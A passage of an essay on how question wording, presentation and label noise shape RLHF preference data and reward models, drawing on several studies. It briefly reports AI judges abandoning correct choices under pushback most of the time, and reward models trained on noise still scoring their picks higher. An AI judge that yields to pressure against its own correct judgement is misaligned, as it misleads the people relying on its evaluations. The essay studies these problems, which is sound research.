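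This can lead the reward model to score one reply above another even when annotators were evenly split between them. Suppose we add a reply C to the boiler example that is much like B but slightly less useful, and assume for simplicity that annotators are perfectly consistent. Those asked which reply is better rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and those asked which is worse rank them B, C, A. If the groups are the same size, A wins half its comparisons with B and half with C, an average of 50%. B wins half its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 75%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, whereas without C they would have tied.

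The theorem assumes unlimited labels, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models fall far short of these conditions, so the theorem describes only a tendency. But it shows that a reply's score can depend on which other replies were in the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average score across hidden contexts from choices alone, no matter how many choices it has, because a choice records which reply someone preferred but not by how much. Their example is a college admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it raises the average score by 1.2 points, yet 80% of the choices favor a reply that leaves the grant out.

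The ranking matches the average if the hidden influence has the same distribution for every reply and is independent across replies. Random lapses of attention might meet this condition, but a question that gives more weight to flaws doesn't, because it affects replies with many flaws more than replies with few.

To test the effect of pooling, they used data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data, with no indication of which question each annotator had answered. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

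| Labels used for training | Scored the harmful reply to a jailbreak higher | Matched annotators' helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures. The two tasks differed in more than their framing, so the table can't show how much changing the frame alone would matter. This is still the clearest example of a reward model blending the answers to two questions that its training data didn't distinguish.

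Their proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. On the combined data, the text of the replies accounted for 53% of the variation in these scores, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate halves. With a score from the low end of the range, the best version scored the harmful reply higher in only 13.4% of cases, and its agreement with the helpfulness labels fell only slightly, to 66.2%. The method can detect that something unrecorded is affecting the labels, but not what it is, because a wide range for a reply could come from two wordings or from two kinds of annotator.

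*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) recommends giving the context to the model explicitly. A reward model given the annotator's question along with the reply could learn separate weights for each wording. Someone would still have to choose which question to give it when it scores new replies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that the single score produced from pooled labels in general depends on how the developers sampled and modelled the comparisons, and isn't a neutral "human preference". Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

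### Choices swapped behind the annotator's back

In a choice blindness experiment, the researcher secretly replaces the option a person picked with the one they rejected, then asks them to explain their choice. In the original version, by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with AI replies and 50 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's data and explained half of their choices. Four of the explanation pages showed the rejected reply under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

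One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The explanation page showed the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised that answer for being specific and accurate.

AI raters classified the explanations and found that 21% clearly drew on the swapped reply. Another 34.5% drew on the reply the person had actually chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to tell. Nine people who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. So although people let 91% of the swaps pass, the share that fooled them must be lower.

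Wu argues that this distinction doesn't matter, because a platform would record the same label from someone who noticed the swap and kept quiet. That would be right if platforms swapped people's choices. But ordinary annotation records the choice a person clicks, and these participants had already clicked before the swap, so the experiment doesn't show that any of their labels were wrong. It also made the swap easy to miss by showing only one of the two replies. Participants agreed with the original labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs may have been close, which would make the choices easy to forget.

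In these results, some people wrote sensible reasons for a choice they hadn't made, so annotators' reasons are weak evidence about what influenced them. A team will therefore learn little about whether its wording affects the labels by asking annotators why they made their choices.

Wu also told 15 AI judges, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other reply. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Much of this resistance depended on the judge's earlier reasoning still being in the conversation. Without it, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every false claim. Open disagreement was far more effective. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median judge gave way 91.4% of the time. AI judges are therefore very sensitive to prompts that hint at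 the preferred answer.

### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu then measured how much wrong labels harm reward models. Wu took about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on comparisons with the original labels.

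Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's reward margin, the average lead in score that a reward model gives the chosen reply. For the larger model, halving the margin took swapping 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, changed little at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

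The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. If a random 10% of labels are swapped, a reply that should get 95% of the votes gets about 86%, and its margin shrinks from 3 to 1.8. A margin of 3 halves when about 15% of labels are swapped, and a very small margin halves at about 25%. The smaller model's margins halved within this range, while the larger model kept its margins at higher swap rates than the formula predicts. Random swaps don't change which reply is ahead if they affect fewer than half the labels, and accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead. With enough data, random swaps should therefore reduce the margin long before they affect accuracy.

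Even so, a model's individual preferences can change much more than its accuracy. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model lost only 0.9 points of accuracy but changed its preference on 11.3% of the test pairs. About 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway if Wu had retrained the model on the original labels with a different random starting point.

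The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins (the clear pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (the close pairs). Most of the signal survived when the clear pairs were swapped, but swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model's preference then changed on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing the most to what a reward model learns. The result is surprising because the training penalty for a wrong label is larger on a clear pair. It is worth replicating, and if it holds up, it matters for framing because a small change in weights can reverse the majority only when two replies are close.

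The last experiment used the reward models to select replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected its highest-scoring reply from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected replies. Selection improved less on a random reply as more labels were swapped, and it gave no improvement when half were swapped.

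Wu points out that every reward model, even the one trained on pure noise, nevertheless gave its chosen reply a higher score when it had more replies to choose from. The highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of 2, whatever the scores measure, so a rising reward should not be treated as a sign of progress. The size of the loss is less certain, because the judge was also a reward model trained on the same dataset, and no person checked the selected replies.

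### Framing isn't random error

Randomly swapping labels reproduces only part of what framing does. Random swaps move the preference rate for every pair towards 50% but leave the better reply ahead, so more labels can make up for them. Framing raises the rate for some replies and lowers it for others, depending on their content, so it can put the wrong reply ahead. Collecting more labels under the same question then only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong order.

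Ordinary testing is also more likely to catch random errors than a framing effect. Wu's test labels had no added errors. If they had contained the same 30% of swaps as the training labels, the smaller model's measured accuracy would have been about 55% instead of about 63%, which might have prompted someone to investigate. Testing does not reveal a framing effect if the test labels were collected with the same question as the training labels.

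Swapping labels only on the close pairs imitates framing better, because it changes one type of pair consistently. But the pairs affected by a frame would depend on their mix of strengths and flaws as well as how close they are, and a frame would rarely reverse every label. The delivery-vehicle experiment fit separate rewards to labels from different questions, but with nine people per question, we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be for chatbot replies.

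### Datasets that contradict each other

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once, and the preferences in them can conflict. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven such datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They trained a small neural network to find common differences between paired replies, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how each one affected a reply's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. To compare datasets, they had another language model check 10,000 pairs from each for the same differences.

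People preferred direct answers and structured formatting in almost every dataset, but many other features helped in one dataset and hurt in another. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a public website where users compare chatbots, but less likely to win in Anthropic's data. An informal tone helped on LMArena and hurt in PRISM. Refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, while going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in Anthropic's data.

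The datasets may conflict partly because their annotators answered different questions, since Anthropic asked some of its annotators to judge harm. But that would be a change of criterion rather than of framing. The datasets also differ in their annotators, prompts and outputs, and any of these differences could produce a conflict without a framing effect.

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets' labels capture different things because the replies varied in different ways. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's replies came from one model, which the researchers had asked to express diverse values, and differed mostly in content.

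Prompts can also mislead a reward model. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant.

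People also disagree when they answer the same question. In Community Alignment, replies in paragraphs did much worse overall than bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A dataset with enough of these annotators would show the opposite preference, even if the question were worded the same way.

So none of these conflicts is by itself evidence of framing, and Movva and colleagues note that the effects they measured are correlations. To isolate the effect of the instruction, a researcher could randomly assign annotators to judge pairs from one dataset under either its own instruction or another dataset's.

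In a reward model trained on the merged data, opposite preferences partly cancel out regardless of what caused the conflict, just as they do for the boiler replies. Developers who want to fix the problem need to know the cause, because rewording the question won't help if the prompts are responsible.

Movva and colleagues also showed that relabelling a small number of pairs can change what a reward model learns about one type of reply. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which users had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. The reward model's accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its accuracy on everything else stayed about the same. A change of wording that moved annotators' choices only on pairs like these could have a similarly large effect on safety while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

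## Which judgements should be used for training, and how should they be collected?

If 65% of annotators prefer the detailed but flawed boiler reply when asked one question and 35% when asked an equivalent one, a developer has to decide which answers to train on. Economists face the same problem when the layout of a form changes how many people join a pension plan, and some of their solutions also work for preference labels.

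### Counting only choices that hold in every frame

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a cautious rule. One option counts as better for a person only if that person never chooses the other when both are available, however the choice is presented. If the person's choices conflict, the rule doesn't rank the two options. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

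To apply the rule, an analyst has to separate the features of an option from the circumstances in which someone chose it. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else makes the decision on the person's behalf. A car's colour is a feature because it stays the same whoever chooses the car, while the time of the choice is a circumstance because it changes when someone else chooses. This test suits RLHF well, since a reward model is used to make decisions on other people's behalf. A reply's length is a feature because it is the same when the reply reaches the user. Its position on the annotator's screen no longer matters at that point, so it is a circumstance.

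Suppose 100 people judge the boiler replies, and 35 prefer A under both questions, 35 prefer B under both, and 30 switch. The rule counts the 70 steady annotators, who are evenly split, and leaves the comparison open for the other 30. But the group shares under each question could be the same if all 100 switched, in which case the rule would have no preferences to count. A team therefore needs within-subject data to apply the rule, and has to deal with carry-over.

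Random variation is a bigger obstacle. Someone who picks A 19 times out of 20 under the same wording has still chosen B once when A was available, so if the researcher asks often enough, almost every comparison is left open. A more workable rule would count one reply as preferred if a clear majority of annotators favour it in every frame. This would keep pairs where moving a reply across the screen changes only the size of its lead, and set aside pairs like the boiler replies. But it gives up the original rule's main attraction, because a majority can now overrule an individual.

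The team must also decide what to do with the pairs it sets aside. If it drops them, the reward model will score those replies according to what it learned from similar pairs. If it labels them as ties, training will push the scores of the two replies in each pair together. Dropping a pair seems better when the team doesn't know which reply is preferable, because a tie label means the replies are equally good.

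Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their rule never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. The proof assumes that the data include choices from larger sets, not just pairs. Suppose someone makes those three choices from pairs, then picks A when all three options are available. They have chosen C over A once and A over C once, so the rule ranks neither above the other and the circle disappears. Preference datasets consist mostly of pairs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

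Bernheim and Rangel's framework lets an analyst exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative circumstances. For example, a team could reasonably discard labels collected on a screen that cut off the end of the longer reply. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state and justify such exclusions, which would rule out dropping a wording just because its results were inconvenient.

### Learning from people who don't switch

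Most datasets contain each person's answer under only one frame, so we can't tell who would have switched under another. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that we can still use the share of each group choosing each option to infer the preferences of people who would answer the same way under either frame, if the frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

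Take the first answers that Lambdin and Shaffer's students gave to the disease problem. The certain programme was the choice of 76% of those who read about lives saved and 27% of those who read about deaths. Assume that nobody moves against the frame, meaning that nobody would choose the certain programme only when reading about deaths. Then the 27% who chose it under "die" would also have chosen it under "saved", and the 24% who gambled under "saved" would also have gambled under "die". The remaining 49% follow the wording. Among the 51% who choose consistently, the share who prefer the certain programme is:

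27 / (27 + 24) = 53%

In general, if the two shares are p and q, and p is larger, the share among consistent choosers is q / (q + 1 − p).

Goldin and Reck assume that nobody moves against the frame. They also assume that people are assigned to frames at random, that the frame doesn't change which option a person really prefers, and that anyone who chooses the same option under both frames prefers it. Lambdin and Shaffer randomised the order of the versions, so their study meets the random assignment assumption. Frisch's students mostly agreed that the two versions of the disease problem should be treated alike, which supports the assumption about real preferences.

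The assumption that nobody moves against the frame is probably false, but it makes little difference here. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, about 7% of students switched in the unexpected direction. If 7% of Lambdin and Shaffer's students would have done the same, then 20% always take the certain programme and 17% never do, so the share of consistent choosers who prefer it is 54% instead of 53%. The small sample is a more serious problem. With 89 students, the 53% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it doesn't show which programme most consistent choosers prefer.

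The method also treats a mistake made under both wordings, such as overlooking the missing insurance document, as a real preference. Goldin and Reck say that their approach removes only mistakes that the observed frames cause.

### What about everyone else?

Extending the 53% to the students who follow the wording also requires assuming that how easily people are swayed is unrelated to what they prefer. Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many cases. People who care a lot about a decision may resist the frame, and they may also want different things from people who don't care. In Goldin and Reck's data on workplace pensions, the employees who were more sensitive to the default option were also more likely to want to enrol.

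Without that assumption, the data give only a range. If nobody moves against the frame, the share of all students who prefer the certain programme lies between the two observed shares, 27% and 76%. If some people do move against it, the range widens to between 3% and 100%. For the boiler replies, the range is 35% to 65% if nobody moves against the frame, but 0% to 100% otherwise, because everybody could have switched.

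Goldin and Reck offer two ways to learn more about the people who switch. One is to compare them with consistent choosers who resemble them. A team could apply the formula separately to experienced and new annotators, then weight the results by the size of each group. This works if preferences and susceptibility are unrelated *within* each group.

The other is to change how susceptible people are to framing without changing what they want, for instance by having some of them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. Annotators who become more susceptible reveal something about the preferences of people who are easily swayed. I would be wary of using this on annotators, though, because someone trying to remember ten digits may also miss an error in a reply.

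These methods matter even to a team that only wants to average its wordings. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a reply under one wording and 50% under the other. An even mixture gives 65%, a lead of 0.62 in the Bradley–Terry formula. But if everyone who prefers the reply under the second wording also prefers it under the first, then 50% of annotators prefer it under both, 20% under neither, and 30% only under the first. Among the annotators whose choice stays the same, 71% prefer the reply, a lead of 0.92. The mixture is closer to 50% because it counts the 30% who change their choice as evenly divided.

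The better target, 65% or 71%, depends on whether those people have a real preference between the replies. If they have no opinion, like the annotators whose answers Ghafouri and colleagues class as non-attitudes, there is a good case for leaving them out. But if the wording obscures a real preference, leaving them out ignores the people whom the frame misled.

### What are the annotators there to do?

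One way to choose between frames is to match the setting where people will use the model. Greenwald judged experimental designs this way. But the separate judgements that come closest to normal chatbot use also favoured the incomplete car registration reply. The principle also gives little guidance on wording, because users don't normally have to say which reply is better or worse.

Another approach is to steer annotators towards the criterion that the training algorithm assumes, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to do with their delivery game. This makes sense when everyone agrees on the goal and annotators only need help expressing it, but it defeats the purpose when researchers want to find out what annotators value.

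In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the decision should depend on the annotator's role. Annotators may be *extending* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may be giving *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have the *authority* to decide how a system should behave. The first two columns of the table give Coyne's roles and examples of suitable questions, and the last applies the roles to framing effects.

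| Role | Example of a question | If equivalent wordings give different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | "Which best fits company policy?" | Use the wording whose labels better match the designers' own |
| Give evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Use the wording that gives more correct answers on items with known answers |
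| Give evidence about a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Report both results, as a pollster would |
| Decide with the public's authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Agree on the wording before anyone sees the votes |

The last row is the hardest to put into practice. Goldin and Reck mention a referendum whose result depends on how the question is worded. Randomising the wording pulls the vote towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority. They suggest that counting only consistent voters may be best. But if annotators have authority because they represent the public, leaving out those who are easily swayed makes the group less representative.

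The annotators' role also affects quality control. A team that uses annotators to extend its own judgement can reject those who disagree with it, but this makes no sense if the annotators are there to represent the public. Coyne also warns against using agreement between annotators as a test of quality when they represent a community, because the community itself may be divided.

Published projects differ in the role they give annotators. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, wrote in 2022 that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they marked down annotator applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne classes the OpenAI project as extension and the Anthropic project as evidence.

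But the roles are often mixed. OpenAI's instructions told annotators to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, which leaves unclear whether they should apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. This is plausible but untested, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators' approach to the task.

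Coyne recommends separate labelling projects for separate qualities. The designers can decide on the model's tone, since it is their product. Labels on medication doses should count as evidence about facts, and labels on offensiveness as evidence about a community's standards. A representative group should decide whether the model takes a stance on political controversies. Coyne's example of a controversy, who won the 2020 US election, shows a difficulty with this scheme, because the question has a factual answer and a representative group could vote for the wrong one.

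Separate projects also cost more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. Coyne acknowledges this, but replies that a single project has the same problem in a less visible form, because any overall score already weights the qualities somehow. I find this convincing. The approach also shows that steering is legitimate when annotators extend the designers' judgement, but not when they represent the public.

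### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Developers could also ask people directly what they value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how well people's answers match the qualities they reward when rating replies. They used PRISM, whose participants said how important qualities such as being factual or creative were to them, and then rated replies from 21 models. The analysis covers seven qualities, 1,396 people and 29,347 replies.

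Reply length had the strongest link with ratings of all the features the researchers measured, although the survey had no question about it. With the other features held constant, a reply one standard deviation longer than the other replies to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first estimated each quality from features of the text, such as using the density of numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't reward the matching text feature any more than other people did. But they gave higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. People's stated priorities therefore corresponded more to impressions of a reply than to anything a computer could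 easily count.

Specific requests were a better guide to how much participants valued length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. A one-standard-deviation increase in requests for shorter answers, relative to requests for longer ones, lowered the reward for length by about 0.8 of its 5.6 points. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests and wrongly flagged some other comments.

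None of this helped much in predicting which reply a person would prefer. A model trained on everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model with no personal information raised it by 1.11. A typical person's history contained only six conversations, which left little to learn from.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the way of asking should match the decision it will inform. A developer who wants to let users control length should ask about length, not about their general priorities. Likewise, a team that worries "Which is better?" leads annotators to favour padded replies should compare how often they pick the longer reply under each wording, because asking them whether they value brevity won't tell it much.

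### A procedure for collecting labels

Suppose a team has 200 annotators who will each judge 100 pairs of replies. The procedure below combines checks that researchers have mostly used separately, so its figures are estimates.

1. Fix the criterion. Decide whose judgement the labels should capture and about which quality, then write a question that names it. In a pilot, show annotators both candidate wordings and ask whether the same reply should win under each, as Frisch did. This catches wordings that ask different questions. The pilot is cheap, but splitting "helpful" into accuracy, completeness and tone could triple the number of labels.

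2. Choose joint or separate presentation. Use side-by-side comparison for content that annotators can check, and separate ratings for how pleasant a reply is to read. Separate ratings take two judgements per pair. Rating a few hundred pairs both ways, by different annotators on the same scale, will show whether the presentation changes the winner.

3. Randomise which reply appears on the left. Comparing how often replies win on each side then reveals any preference for one side. This costs almost nothing.

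4. Assign equivalent wordings to annotators at random. Half of them see "Which reply is better?" throughout, and half see "Which reply is worse?" This measures the average framing effect, which the team should also calculate for separate types of pair, such as those where one reply is unsafe. The main cost is that half the labels may turn out to come from a wording the team doesn't want.

5. Repeat a small subset. Near the end, each annotator judges five earlier pairs again, mixed with new ones. Half of the annotators keep their wording and half switch, with the same delay and left–right order for both groups. The difference in their flip rates shows how much switching the new wording causes. This adds 1,000 labels, or 5%.

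6. Analyse first answers separately. Here that means the labels that annotators gave before they saw the other wording or any repeats. Comparing them with the later answers gives a rough idea of how large the carry-over is. This needs no extra labels, but costs some precision.

7. Record the frame and order with every label. The record should include the exact question, the version of the guidelines and screen, the side each reply was on, the label's place in the session and a code for the annotator. This takes a little programming and storage. Without it, nobody can estimate the influence of the question later.

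If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, comparing the two randomly assigned groups of 100 annotators can reliably detect a gap of about 5 points in how often they prefer the longer reply. If all 20,000 labels were independent, it could detect a gap of 2 points. The repeats measure how often annotators flip their choice, and they are less sensitive. With 500 repeats under each condition and an ordinary flip rate of around 20%, they can reliably detect an increase of about 7 points in that rate.

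That is enough to find a minority who reverse completely. If 10% of annotators switch towards the longer reply and 10% switch away from it, the group shares stay the same, but the flip rate could rise by as much as 20 points. A small shift that everyone shares would not show up in the repeats. If every annotator becomes 10 points less likely to prefer the longer reply, the flip rate rises by only 1 point under the earlier formula, although the shift would be easy to detect by comparing groups.

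Annotators who misread "Which reply is worse?" may click the better reply. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A and the wording has no effect on their preference, but 10% of those who see "worse" answer as if it said "better". The share recorded as preferring A is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, which looks like a framing effect of 6 points. Including some pairs with an obvious winner helps to detect this, because misreading reverses labels on those pairs too, while weighing strengths and flaws differently should hardly affect them.

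### When is a between-subject check enough?

A team that trains one reward model on everyone's votes can often skip having the same annotators judge each pair under both wordings. It mainly needs to know whether another wording would produce different scores, and it can find out by randomly assigning annotators to wordings. If as many annotators switch towards a reply as switch away from it, the vote totals for that pair stay the same, and so does what a Bradley–Terry model learns from them.

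The repeats become worthwhile when individual answers matter. A team needs them to estimate how many annotators hold a steady preference, to check whether some people's answers shift away from the option the frame favours, or to train a model on each person's own labels. Even then, five repeats per person can help describe the group but are too few to reveal much about any one annotator.

A between-subject check may also be the only practical option when annotators would immediately recognise the new wording as the reverse of the earlier question.

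A project that has already settled on one question may need only a short test at the start. Lambert describes a typical data vendor contract as lasting about six weeks, with the early weeks set aside for calibration and a larger share of the early data thrown away. Testing two wordings during those early weeks would delay the project very little. In a $500,000 contract, which Lambert treats as small, adding 5% more labels for the repeats would cost about $25,000 if the price rose in proportion.

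A test of how wording affects labels shouldn't be trusted indefinitely. Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect labels on replies from the model they are currently training or a closely related one. As the model changes, the strengths and flaws of its replies will change, and the effect of the wording may change too. A test on last year's replies, which had more obvious mistakes, could overstate the effect or miss a new one.

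### What do developers disclose?

Outsiders can rarely find out which of these steps a company has taken. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and says that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model along with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Vendors' contracts often prohibit publishing the data by default. Lambert also notes that researchers haven't studied well how subtle interface changes affect users, so even the companies may not know how much their own interfaces matter.

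*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) analyses RLHF as a combination of survey research and content moderation. RLHF gathers and combines people's judgements as a survey does, and the result determines what a model is allowed to say, which resembles moderation. The paper focuses on how developers select and instruct the people who rate outputs. Its evidence includes OpenAI's technical reports, product documentation and system cards (documents that describe a model and its safety tests) from 2017 onwards.

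They argue that current projects, judged as surveys, fall short of established standards for construct validity (whether a question measures the quality it is supposed to measure) and for defining the population, since it is often unclear whose views the labels represent. They also criticise how developers combine and interpret the answers. They find that moderation rules are embedded so deeply in these systems that outsiders have difficulty examining them, and conclude that developers disclose too little for people with different values to evaluate a deployed model properly.

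I think the comparison with surveys is fair. A newspaper that reported a poll without the question would get complaints, and the experiments on wording and layout give similar reasons to want the question behind a preference dataset. But the documents examined all came from OpenAI, so they can't show whether it discloses more or less than its competitors.

The secrecy has some exceptions. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT's annotators, and Anthropic's 2022 paper included a screenshot of the interface its crowdworkers used, but we can't tell from either what annotators see today.

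Coyne gives another reason for disclosure. A company might describe its annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while steering them towards its own policy. It would then appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with people who had little say in it. Publishing the exact question, the guidelines and a screenshot would make this easier to detect, without requiring the company to release any labels or private conversations.
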